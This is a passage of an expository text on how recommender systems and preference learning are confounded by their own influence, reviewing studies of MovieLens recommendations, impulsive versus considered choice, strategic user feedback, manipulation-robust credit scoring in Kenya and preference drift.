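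### A recommendation experiment with real viewers

MovieLens also hosted a field experiment that measured how much a recommendation changes what people watch. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings for each user. They sorted these into groups of three with nearly equal predictions, and randomly assigned one film from each group to each of three sets.

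MovieLens neither asked users about films in the control set nor recommended them. For films in the exposure set, a survey showed users the title and poster and asked what rating they would expect to give the film and how sure they were. Films in the recommendation set could also appear in the survey, and the site's home page displayed eight of them at a time as "top picks", each with a predicted rating for that user. The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021. Users can't watch films on MovieLens, so the researchers relied on their reports of what they had watched. The site is non-commercial and exists to give good recommendations, so users had little reason to misreport.

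By the stricter of two measures, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the films they were only asked about in the survey and 3.2% of the recommended films. These figures exclude groups in which the site neither asked about nor recommended any film. The looser measure counts every new rating as a viewing, though people may have watched some of those films long before. On that measure, the figures are 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%. The estimated effect of merely drawing attention to a film therefore varies a lot with the measure, but on both measures users watched a much larger share of the recommended films than of the control films.

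The experiment assigned films at random within groups that each user was predicted to like equally, so a taste for particular films can't explain the gap. A system that didn't account for its own recommendations would still attribute the gap to taste. If it converted viewing rates into scores with the function σ, it would give a film watched 3.2% of the time a score 1 point higher than a film watched 1.2% of the time. This is as large as the gap in the example of the documentary and the sitcom, but here the site's recommendations caused all of it.

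Aridor and colleagues argue that recommendations work partly by giving people information. But on average, a recommendation had no detectable effect on how sure users were about a film or on how close their expected rating was to the site's prediction. It had an effect only when users had been unsure. For the most uncertain users, the estimates imply that a recommendation reduced uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and brought the expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the site's prediction.

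These are small changes. Users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it, and 2 to 3 points less likely if they were completely unsure about it rather than completely sure. If these relations are causal, the measured changes in belief explain only about 0.1 of the 1.8 points that a recommendation added to viewing. The true share is probably larger, because the survey asked only about films that users hadn't yet watched, which left out anyone whom a recommendation had already persuaded to watch the film.

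Effort may explain some of the rest, because a top pick was on the home page, one click from its trailer and synopsis. Recommending a film raised the chance that a user would open its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while asking about it in the survey had no effect. Users who opened the page became more certain, and their expectations moved about 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction, but they chose to look and may have differed from users who didn't. The experiment separates tastes from the effect of a recommendation very well, but it can't fully separate the effect of the information in a recommendation from the effect of making the film easier to find.

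To do better, researchers need to know what people believed before they chose, including what they believed about the options they never chose. Ordinary logs don't record these beliefs. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a way to collect them on the same site. Such data could help the developer in the earlier example of the long answers separate tastes from beliefs.

### Impulsive and considered choices

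*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person as having two sets of tastes instead of one. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, like someone who reaches for another potato chip because the last one was good. "System 2" thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform. The model treats system 2's preferences as what the person really wants, and assumes the platform is trying to serve those preferences.

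A user looks at one item after another. While system 2 is interested, each item brings a value v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, the user gains nothing from further items but may not leave, because each item has a probability p of appealing to system 1, which then moves straight on to the next. The average number of items in a session is

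T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

where the first part is what the user wanted and the second is the excess. The average net value of the session is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The platform can measure T but not S. Setting v = 2 and W = 1 shows how poor a proxy T can be for S.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed (T) | Net value to user (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
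| Harder to stop | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, sessions have grown from two items to three, so a platform that tracks average session length sees the same improvement in both. But the user is better off in only one of them and has lost half the original value in the other. The last row is where a platform would end up if it could vary only p and tried to maximize session length. If p were any higher, S would be negative and system 2 would stop visiting, so the platform would see engagement rise steadily and then T drop suddenly from four to zero.

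More detailed records of session length don't necessarily help. Swapping p and q changes S but leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. A user who wants a lot and stops easily can therefore have the same distribution as a user who wants little and struggles to stop.

Both the content of a feed and its design affect p. If a platform turns on autoplay, system 2 has fewer chances to step in, so p rises even though the videos and the user's considered preferences are the same. Suggesting a break has the opposite effect. The design therefore helps determine which of the two sets of preferences the log records. Offering more videos to choose from has mixed effects. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of catching system 1's attention, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three will, but three thumbnails also give system 2 a better selection when it does get to choose.

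Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using such features as tests. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, p was probably high. If they carry on, they probably wanted to. Platforms could also survey people after a session, or check whether fewer people visit when sessions are longer. Each test requires an assumption about how the feature affects p and q, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't supply it. They also have to assume in advance that the considered preferences are the real ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can avoid assumptions of this kind. In the model, appealing to impulse isn't always bad for the user. If more gripping videos are also more worthwhile, so that v rises with p, the user can gain from increases in both up to a point.

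### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on a real feed. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by how likely a user was to respond, for instance by replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the ten that the ranking would have shown them first and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

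Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and the political ones expressed more hostility towards the other side, by 0.24. In earlier randomised tests at Twitter, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, and time spent was the measure the ranking was built on.

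This is roughly what one would expect if angry political tweets have a high p, but the audit didn't test that explanation. It surveyed participants about tweets and didn't observe them scrolling. Some may have said they didn't want angry tweets because that seemed the respectable answer. If so, their behaviour would be a better guide to their tastes than their survey answers.

Asking people what they prefer also has side effects. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by stated preference, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. They had only about twenty tweets per person to re-rank, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better.

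The ranking influenced even the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feed and writers may learn to produce posts that rank highly. The audit compared two feeds at one moment, so it can't show how large this influence was, or whether the ranking had any lasting effect on what users wanted.

### AI search and shopping assistants

A conversational assistant can change a person's options, beliefs and effort at once. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked residents of New York and New Jersey to pick a live event from a catalogue of several thousand, with a chance of winning tickets to it. One group had menus for date and type of event and a plain search box, a second had only an AI chat window, and a third had the menums and an AI search box. All three groups used the same catalogue, and the researchers checked that the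 same query produced the same list in each. They then measured how much people would pay for the event they had picked, using a procedure that makes answering truthfully the best strategy.

People with menus and AI valued their chosen event about 22% more than people with chat alone did, and the chat-only group spent 26% more time on the task. Neither adding AI to the menus nor using a newer model for the chat made a significant difference.

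The chat window didn't show what kinds of events were available, so people had to guess. They often asked for things the catalogue didn't contain, and they searched too narrowly. Writing requests also took effort, and many people then settled for one of the first suggestions instead of reading the list carefully. Searching narrowly and settling early were both correlated with lower valuations, but the experiment didn't assign anyone to do either, so it can't show that they caused the lower valuations. People who already had a particular artist, venue or team in mind did just as well with chat.

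The researchers assigned people to the three interfaces, so there is no reason to think those who got chat had different tastes in events. A recommender trained on their choices would learn about their guesses and their patience with typing as well as which events they like.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment at the *Washington Post*. Over 38 days in late 2024, the newspaper randomly assigned 37,561 readers who searched its website to see either the usual list of articles or the same list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. With the AI answer, the share of searches that led to a click on the usual list fell by 21 percentage points. Clicks on cited articles rose by 14 points, and follow-up searches without a click rose by 11. Readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they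 opened about 6% more articles in total.

The ten most popular topics also made up a smaller share of what the average reader consumed, 36.7% with AI answers compared with 40.7% without. These figures count an answer as consumed once it appeared on the page, whether or not anyone read it. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that readers with AI answers were searching for less popular topics. Without the search data, an analyst might have concluded from the change in consumption that readers had developed broader interests.

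Clicks also came to mean something different. On the old page, a reader who wanted to know something usually had to open an article. With an answer at the top, readers who don't click may have lost interest or found what they needed, and those who do click may want more detail or doubt the answer. A system trained on clicks from the old page would rate the results as less relevant because of the 18% drop in articles opened per search, even though the list beneath the answer had not changed.

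Google's users show a similar pattern. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The study observed ordinary browsing, and Google may show summaries mainly for questions that a short answer can settle, so the summaries may not cause the whole difference. The *Washington Post* experiment suggests that they cause some of it.

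Shopping could move further in this direction. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a theoretical paper, starts with shoppers who compare only the products a platform hosts. An AI assistant can search more widely and offer each shopper a personal shortlist of two products, possibly including one from elsewhere. The shopper still compares the two, so the choice reveals something about their tastes to anyone who knows the shortlist. An AI agent instead picks one product, and the shopper only decides whether to buy it. The data then show whether the shopper accepted that product, but not how they would compare it with the alternatives.

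## People who change their feedback because it trains the system

A shopper who turns down an AI agent's pick may dislike the product, or may want to teach the agent to pick cheaper things next time. A refusal meant to teach the agent is strategic feedback, which can change when the system's rule changes, even if people's tastes and the items on offer stay the same.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, define it by comparing two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way is most enjoyable at the time. A strategic user also counts the items that will come later, and has some belief about how the platform will choose them. Let U(Z, B) be what a user gets from responding to item Z with behaviour B. The naive user picks the B that makes U(Z, B) as large as possible for the current item. The strategic user picks a way of responding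 that maximises the expected total

U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T),

where T is the number of items. If T is 1, the two behave identically.

Their example is a cat video, to which we can add invented numbers. Watching the video is worth 1 to the user and skipping it is worth 0.2. If the user watches, the platform will show mostly cats, and the next nine items will be worth 0.3 each. If the user skips, the platform will show a mixture, and those items will be worth 0.6 each. The naive user watches, because 1 is more than 0.2, and gets 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The strategic user skips and gets 0.2 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.6. The two users have the same tastes but leave opposite data, and the strategic user's skip looks the same as a skip by someone who dislikes cats.

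The strategic user's choice depends on how many items are still to come. Watching is better with only two (1.6 against 1.4), and skipping is better with three or more. The choice also depends on what the user believes about the platform. If the user thinks that only likes count, the best plan is to watch the video without liking it, for a total of 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. The log then shows a complete view and no like. The belief about the platform's rule plays the same role as expected inflation in Lucas's Phillips curve, since a change in it changes behaviour even when tastes stay the same.

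### An experiment with a music player

Platforms can't easily detect strategic feedback, because changing the algorithm usually changes what people see as well. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem by building a music player that chose songs at random, regardless of feedback, from 196 popular tracks in 16 genres. They varied only how they described the algorithm to listeners. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in very unusual ways.

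Each participant had two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. Before the first session, half of them read that an algorithm would learn their preferences and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music people in general like. The researchers asked everyone to use the player in the first session as they would a service like Spotify. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told another that it would pay more attention to how long people listened to each song, and gave a third no new information.

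In the second session, people who thought likes and dislikes counted rated an average of 11.7 songs, while people who thought listening time counted rated 6.4. Adjusted for first-session behaviour, the first group rated 2.9 more songs than people with no new information, and the second group rated 3.0 fewer. A platform that treated likes as a direct record of taste would conclude that the first group had much stronger opinions about music.

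People who were promised recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who were not, made 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song, and clicked the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They also spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think they hurried through the songs to give the algorithm more to learn from, instead of staying with the ones they enjoyed.

Some results did not match what the theory suggests. The description of the algorithm had no significant effect on early skips or average listening time. People who thought listening time counted should have listened longer to songs they wanted more of and cut the others short, so their listening times should have varied more. They did, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

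The researchers found no strong evidence that the description mattered more to people who expected recommendations. It should have, if people adjust their likes to get better recommendations. Cen and colleagues suggest that some people adapt to algorithms out of habit and kept doing so in the study. But some participants may instead have taken the description as an instruction.

Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers can't be the main explanation for their results. Each person saw only one account of the study's purpose, with no hint of which actions mattered. Yet people who expected recommendations clicked more on controls that nobody had mentioned, and people who thought that listening time counted also cut back on likes, which their instructions didn't mention. The promise of recommendations led people under 35 to make 5.6 more early skips but older people only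 1.3 more, and a wish to please researchers is unlikely to depend on age in this way. The promise also led frequent users of music services, who presumably have more to gain from good recommendations, to give 4.7 more ratings, compared with 1.5 more for other people.

These arguments are more convincing for the promise of recommendations than for the description of the algorithm. But for a developer who trains on the data, the motive matters less than the result. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the groups should have had similar tastes, and both heard songs from the same bank. Participants given one description still gave about 80% more ratings than those given the other.

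In a survey afterwards, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% of people as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% is a rough figure, because it had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points and the question suggested the behaviour.

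The answers are more useful for showing how people change their feedback. One participant wanted more punk, so they liked a song they hated by the band Blink-182, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others avoid liking songs they enjoy, in case similar ones fill their feed. Some use private browsing or keep several accounts, and one likes and dislikes things on YouTube almost at random to stay unpredictable. Likes can therefore overstate or understate what someone wants, so a platform can't fix the problem by giving every like less weight.

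### What happens when the platform changes its rule

Strategic feedback can help a platform. In the example, the user's skip keeps the platform from filling the feed with cats that the user would soon tire of. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, prove a version of this in a model where the platform commits to an algorithm and the user responds. If the algorithm stays fixed and the user's interests are close enough to the platform's, strategic users can benefit the platform by supplying cues that it would otherwise miss.

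The same data can mislead the platform when it uses them for something else. Suppose it switches to an algorithm that shows the same varied feed whether or not the user watches one cat video. Watching is now worth 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4 and skipping is still worth 5.6, so the user would watch. A platform that relies on the old records will predict a skip and never offer the video. The 2023 model also shows that allowing for more kinds of user, which normally improves a platform's predictions, can leave the platform worse off when users are strategic.

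Tests of new algorithms can mislead in the same way. Cen and colleagues point out that when a platform tries a new algorithm on some of its users, they may like the recommendations less and press the like button more often to correct them. The platform will see more likes and probably conclude that people prefer the new algorithm.

People with unusual tastes may have to distort their feedback the most. Cen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, in which users exaggerate what sets them apart from other groups, and this affects minorities in particular. As an invented example, suppose that most listeners like 90% of pop songs, while a smaller group likes 60% of them and also loves folk. A folk lover who honestly likes the first three pop songs looks like a typical pop fan, because three likes are about 3.4 times as probable from a pop fan (0.9³ against 0.6³).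 Withholding one of those likes makes the evidence favor the folk group by about 1.8 to 1, so the folk lover has to hide a song they enjoyed to get the right feed, while a pop fan can get theirs by being honest.

A platform that suspects its users of rationing their likes might respond by tracking a signal they don't control, such as how fast they scroll. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry warn that users will find out, change how they scroll and trust the platform less. They also doubt that waiting before using new data helps, because people tend to think about how a platform uses their data and not much about when.

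They would prefer platforms to remove the reason for strategic feedback. They call an algorithm trustworthy if it gives users no incentive to be strategic and guarantees them a minimum payoff. The second algorithm in the cat example gives no such incentive, because watching is the best choice both now and in the long run. They also suggest that platforms let users choose between algorithms and say what they want. These measures could make clicks easier to interpret, but only if users believe the platform works as described.

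Someone using an AI assistant that remembers past conversations is in much the same position as the viewer of the cat video. A user who asks about a friend's illness might reasonably worry that later answers will assume the illness is their own, and might leave out details or start a separate account.

The people who compare responses for RLHF have a weaker personal incentive, because one person's ratings barely affect a model trained on many thousands. But they may still want to teach the model something, like the readers in the earlier example who stopped favouring long answers for fear that every answer would become long. This motive can also exaggerate a real preference. If raters who choose the shorter answer 60% of the time start choosing it 95% of the time to teach the assistant to be brief, the fitted gap grows from 0.4 points to about 2.9. The music experiment makes such a shift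 plausible, because people changed their ratings to suit the description even when they expected no recommendations, but it didn't involve an assistant.

### Scoring rules that allow for gaming

Another approach is to accept that people will adapt and to predict how. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, did this for a case where people's interests conflict with those of whoever runs the system. Many lenders in Kenya decide how much to lend by analysing how applicants use their phones. Applicants who learn which behaviours raise their credit limit can imitate them. The paper cites a news report of a fraudster who worked out one lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

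The method starts with a simple scoring rule, in which a person's payment is a + w × x. Here x is some behaviour, such as the number of texts sent in a week, and w is the reward for each one. Left alone, the person would send x₀ texts. Sending a different number is a nuisance that costs (c/2)(x − x₀)², so small changes are easy and large ones get steadily harder. The person does best by choosing

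x = x₀ + w/c.

The change in behaviour is the reward divided by the difficulty c. In the Kenyan data, c was about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, with rewards measured in US cents. A reward of half a cent would therefore lead a typical person to send about 14 more texts a week but make only one more call.

If everyone sent 14 extra texts, the scorer could subtract 14 from each total and lose no information. The harm comes from some people gaming the rule more than others. If one person adds 10 texts and another adds 20, the gap reflects their skill at gaming, but the rule counts it as a difference in income or creditworthiness. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that people at the 90th percentile of this skill found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

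A standard method picks the weights that best predict the outcome from x₀, the behaviour in the training data. The robust method picks the weights that will predict best from x₀ + w/c, the behaviour those weights will produce. This usually means putting less weight on behaviours that are easy to fake. It is more flexible than dropping them altogether, a common practice that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, compare to assuming that every behaviour is either effortless or impossible to fake. An easily faked behaviour can still be informative, and can become more so if the people who find it easiest to fake are the ones the scorer is looking for.

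To test the method, the researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, the researchers paid people the same amount whatever they did, to measure their normal behaviour. In other weeks, they rewarded a single behaviour, such as with 12 shillings for each incoming call, to measure how hard it was to change. People changed their behaviour roughly in proportion to the reward, as the formula requires, although they reacted less to penalties. Behaviours that depend on other people were harder to change. For example, it was harder for people to change how many texts they received than how many they sent.

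In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if their phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's. The researchers randomly varied whether the app used a standard rule or a robust one, and whether it showed people the rule. The standard rule for income paid 0.63 cents per call made and deducted 0.40 cents per text sent. The robust rule cut the weight on calls by only 13%, but the weight on texts sent by 73%.

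The table shows the typical error, which is the gap in dollars between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics. It covers all the characteristics the researchers tried to predict.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from normal behaviour, with no gaming | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Actual error, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual error, rule shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |
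| Model's forecast of the error, rule shown | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Showing people the standard rule raised the error by 23% compared with keeping it hidden, while showing them the robust rule instead raised it by only 9.3%. So when people could see the rule, the robust version's error was 11% lower than the standard one's. For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. The rules weren't very good predictors to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in people's incomes.

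The last row of the table tests the structural model. Using only data from the earlier stages, Björkegren and colleagues forecast the error of the robust rule to within about 3%, but they greatly overestimated how much gaming would harm the standard rule. Their model correctly predicted which rule would do better, but not by how much.

A scorer who can't run such experiments might ask people how hard each behaviour is to fake. The researchers tried this with 171 people, including academics and research staff. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Even so, in simulations, a rule based on the guesses predicted one of two characteristics much better than the standard rule did, and the other about as well.

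If every loan applicant spends an hour a week faking calls, the lender may still rank them correctly, but each of them has wasted that hour. Björkegren and colleagues show how a scorer could count this wasted effort as a harm when choosing the weights. They exclude cases where the rewarded behaviour improves the outcome, as when a student studies to pass a test.

Recommender systems would be harder to correct in this way. In Kenya, the researchers set the rewards themselves, so they knew exactly what people stood to gain from each text. A listener who withholds a like gains better recommendations, and their value depends on the listener's tastes, which the platform is trying to learn. In the cat example, the platform would have to know the 0.3 and the 0.6 before it could interpret the skip. However, listeners mostly want the system to learn their tastes accurately, whereas loan applicants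 want to look richer than they are. Telling listeners which actions count may therefore produce more informative feedback, even though telling loan applicants the same thing encourages gaming.

### Whether people have to understand the rule

Lucas concluded from his critique that a government can predict how people will respond to a policy only if it follows a rule they understand. If it acts arbitrarily or in secret, economists can't work out what people will expect, as with the new tax credit of 1962, so they can't predict what people will do.

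The Kenyan experiment allows a fairly direct test, because some people saw the rule and others knew only the goal, such as resembling a high earner. When Björkegren and colleagues showed people the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% when they hid it. Most of these estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence individually, but the contrast fits Lucas's argument. People who couldn't see the rule still responded to the incentive, but they often guessed wrong about what the rule rewarded. For example, the income rule penalised sending texts, but people who knew only the goal sent slightly more of them on average.

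In another respect, the results count against Lucas. Assuming that people would behave as normal gave the best forecast of a hidden rule's accuracy, and the standard rule's error was only about 3% higher than it would have been if they had. People's wrong guesses about the rule went in various directions and did little harm overall. A scorer who keeps the rule secret may therefore predict its performance fairly well, at least for a while. But each challenge lasted only a week, and the researchers never gave people a hidden challenge after showing them the rule for the same characteristic. A lender's customers have months to experiment and can share what they find, so a secret rule could work well until it suddenly fails, as it did for the lender with the $30,000 loss.

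Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that people understand it, either. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that people in the study's focus groups struggled with decimals and complicated formulas. The app therefore offered "3 Ksh per 10 text messages sent" instead of 0.3 shillings per text, and no rule used more than three behaviours. The app also had sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn. The researchers also report that participants, when they joined, discussed ways to change their phone use. A modern recommender may combine thousands of signals in ways that nobody could show on a phone screen, so its users would have to act on a simplified idea of it whatever the company published.

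The music experiment suggests that Lucas's condition is stricter than it needs to be. The player had no algorithm choosing the songs, so there was no rule for people to understand, yet the researchers correctly predicted that people who thought likes counted would use them more. To predict behaviour, they needed to know what people believed the rule was, and the belief didn't have to be true. People with no new information also rated more songs than those who thought that listening time counted, which suggests that they already believed likes matter.

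Announcing a rule is one way to make people's beliefs predictable. A company that won't announce its rule could ask users which actions they think affect their feed, and check whether those who think likes matter use them differently. If the company later changes its algorithm without telling anyone, users may keep responding to the old one until they notice a change in their feed.

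## Whether recommender systems change what people want

Someone who hears a lot of jazz because a music app keeps recommending it may end up wanting more jazz. Economists have long disagreed about whether to call this a change of taste. The answer matters for Lucas's proposal, which depends on tastes staying fixed when policy changes.

### Fixed tastes or formed preferences

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. When behaviour changes, they look for a change in prices or incomes, and they define both very broadly. In their theory, people don't want a record or a concert ticket for its own sake. They want music appreciation, which they produce for themselves:

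M = f(t, S)

Here M is the amount of appreciation, t is the time spent listening and S is the listener's skill at appreciating music. Listening increases S, so each later hour produces more appreciation.

Suppose a beginner needs an hour of listening for one unit of appreciation, and after a year of practice needs only half an hour. If the listener goes from 2 units a week to 6, weekly listening time rises from two hours to three. If the listener goes from 2 units to only 3, it falls to an hour and a half. In both cases the listener consumes more appreciation because each unit takes less time, but still values it the same relative to other things.

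Stigler and Becker treat harmful addiction as the reverse case. Each dose of heroin reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so a user may take more while getting less euphoria. They explain habits by the effort of making decisions, since a shopper who returns to the same shop avoids searching again. They argue that advertising changes people's beliefs, correctly or not, about what a product will do for them.

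They conceded that their thesis can't be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. It is also very hard to refute, because whenever behaviour changes, an economist can either say that tastes changed or keep them fixed by adding another skill or cost to the model. The dispute is therefore partly about definitions. The practised listener's taste has changed if the outcome they value is defined as an hour of jazz, but not if it is defined as music appreciation.

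Either way, a recommender can't rely on its old data. If its recommendations raise S, a model fitted when S was low will underestimate how much people enjoy jazz now, even if their deepest tastes don't change. The definition matters more for judging whether people are better off. Stigler and Becker concluded that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences would be worse off if someone stopped them from using it. That conclusion depends on tastes being fixed. If the drug changes what the user values, we first have to decide which tastes should count.

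Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, took the other side, arguing that markets and other economic institutions shape people's values, tastes and personalities, and that economists who ignore this cannot properly predict or evaluate the effects of a new policy. By preferences he means any reason for behaviour that belongs to the person, other than beliefs and capacities, so the term covers habits, addictions and moral commitments as well as tastes.

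Bowles describes several ways this could happen. People come to like things they have often been exposed to. A factory worker promoted to foreman may adopt other foremen's opinions because giving orders clashes with the worker's old ones. In an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, less than four hours of assigned tasks changed people's attitudes, including abstract values about the individual and society that nobody had mentioned to them. Bowles acknowledges that little of the evidence he reviewed would convince a confirmed sceptic.

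He also proposed a way to tell a change in preferences from a change in behaviour alone. A changed preference should explain what people do in situations other than the one that changed it. To test this for a recommender, researchers could randomly assign two groups to different feeds for several months, then offer both the same items on a site that makes no recommendations. If the groups choose alike, the feeds changed only what people saw or how easily they could find it. If they still choose differently, something about the people has changed.

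A change that persists when people switch sites could still be a change in skill or belief, because people take both with them. To rule these out, researchers would have to give both groups the same information and include choices in which the skill is useless. For instance, a feed full of quarrels might make people better at following quarrels, but that skill wouldn't explain it if they also became keener to punish strangers in an unrelated game. None of the experiments below met both conditions. They measured ratings, habits and opinions, which are easier to measure than tastes and can change when tastes don't.

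### A model of drifting preferences

Matrix factorisation normally represents a user by a fixed set of numbers. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) let each recommendation change those numbers. They adapted a rule from earlier research on political opinions, under which people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike.

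Let p be the user's list of numbers and q the item's. The user's affinity for the item is a = p·q, the sum of the products of matching numbers. After each recommendation,

new p = p + η × a × q, rescaled to length 1.

The number η sets how easily people are influenced. Because of the rescaling, only the balance between a user's interests matters, and affinity always lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose the first number measures a user's liking for politics, the second measures their liking for music, and the user starts at (0.50, 0.87). The platform shows a purely political video, q = (1, 0), so the affinity is 0.50. With η = 0.1, the rule adds 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05 to the first number, which gives (0.55, 0.87), or (0.54, 0.84) after rescaling. Each further political video divides the ratio of the second number to the first by 1.1 again. After 20 videos in total, the user is at (0.97, 0.25) and cares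 mostly about politics.

The table shows the affinity for political videos of this user and two others who start out nearly indifferent.

| Affinity at the start | After 1 video | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.56 | −1.00 |

The last two users start out almost alike but end up at opposite extremes after watching the same videos. In this way, the rule can polarise a population even without personalisation.

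The second row is the most worrying for anyone who learns preferences from ratings. This user's ratings of political videos climb from 0.10 to nearly 1 if the platform keeps recommending them, and any other item with a slightly positive affinity would eventually have done as well. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit however long the platform repeats such an item. High ratings in this model are therefore very weak evidence of good recommendations, though a platform that saw them would probably conclude that it had found what the user wanted. If each user keeps getting the nearest available item, the preferences of users with similar interests also converge on that item, and their initial differences disappear.

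A platform could try to keep a user's preferences in place by mixing items on either side of them. Suppose two items each lie 30 degrees from the user's original preferences, one on each side. With η = 0.1, showing the first item moves the user about 2.3 degrees towards it, and then showing the second brings the user back to within about 0.1 degrees of the starting point. Showing only the first item 20 times would move the user 25 degrees. Dean and Morgenstern prove a general version of this result for random mixtures, provided people become less impressionable over time and the catalogue contains suitable items. The platform also has to know the original preferences, which it can usually learn only by making recommendations that may change them.

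These results follow from the assumed rule, which could be wrong. People get bored, for example, which would push them away from whatever they have just seen a lot of. Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, built separate models of preference change from three psychological effects: growing to like what is familiar, repeating what has been rewarding, and getting used to pleasures until they feel ordinary. The models behaved differently in simulations, so a developer would need to know which effect dominates before trying to correct for drift. Rising ratings alone wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. The user in the second row might have acquired a new taste, or might, as Stigler and Becker would suggest, have learned enough about politics to enjoy the videos more.

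### Ratings that follow the prediction

People's ratings can change without any lasting change in the people themselves. In laboratory experiments published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people artificially high or low predicted ratings for television shows and jokes. The ratings people then gave moved towards the predictions. This is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The size of the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not simply repeating the last number they saw.

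Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars, but the site predicts 4 and the viewer's rating moves a quarter of the way towards that prediction, to 3.25. The true error was 1 star, but the site measures an error of only 0.75 and will correct itself too little.

The experiments measured what people reported right after they saw a prediction. They don't show that anyone would choose differently a month later, or would enjoy the next show of that kind more. Someone unsure whether a show deserves 3 or 4 stars may just take the prediction as a hint about how to use the scale. The finding is mainly a reason to collect some ratings before showing people a prediction.

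### Habits and self-control

Past use can also make further use more attractive, which economists call habit formation. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested for it by paying people to cut back and then measuring their use after the payments stopped. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, of whom 1,938 completed the study. An app recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

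The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. During those weeks, this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, or 39% less. The gap was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that.

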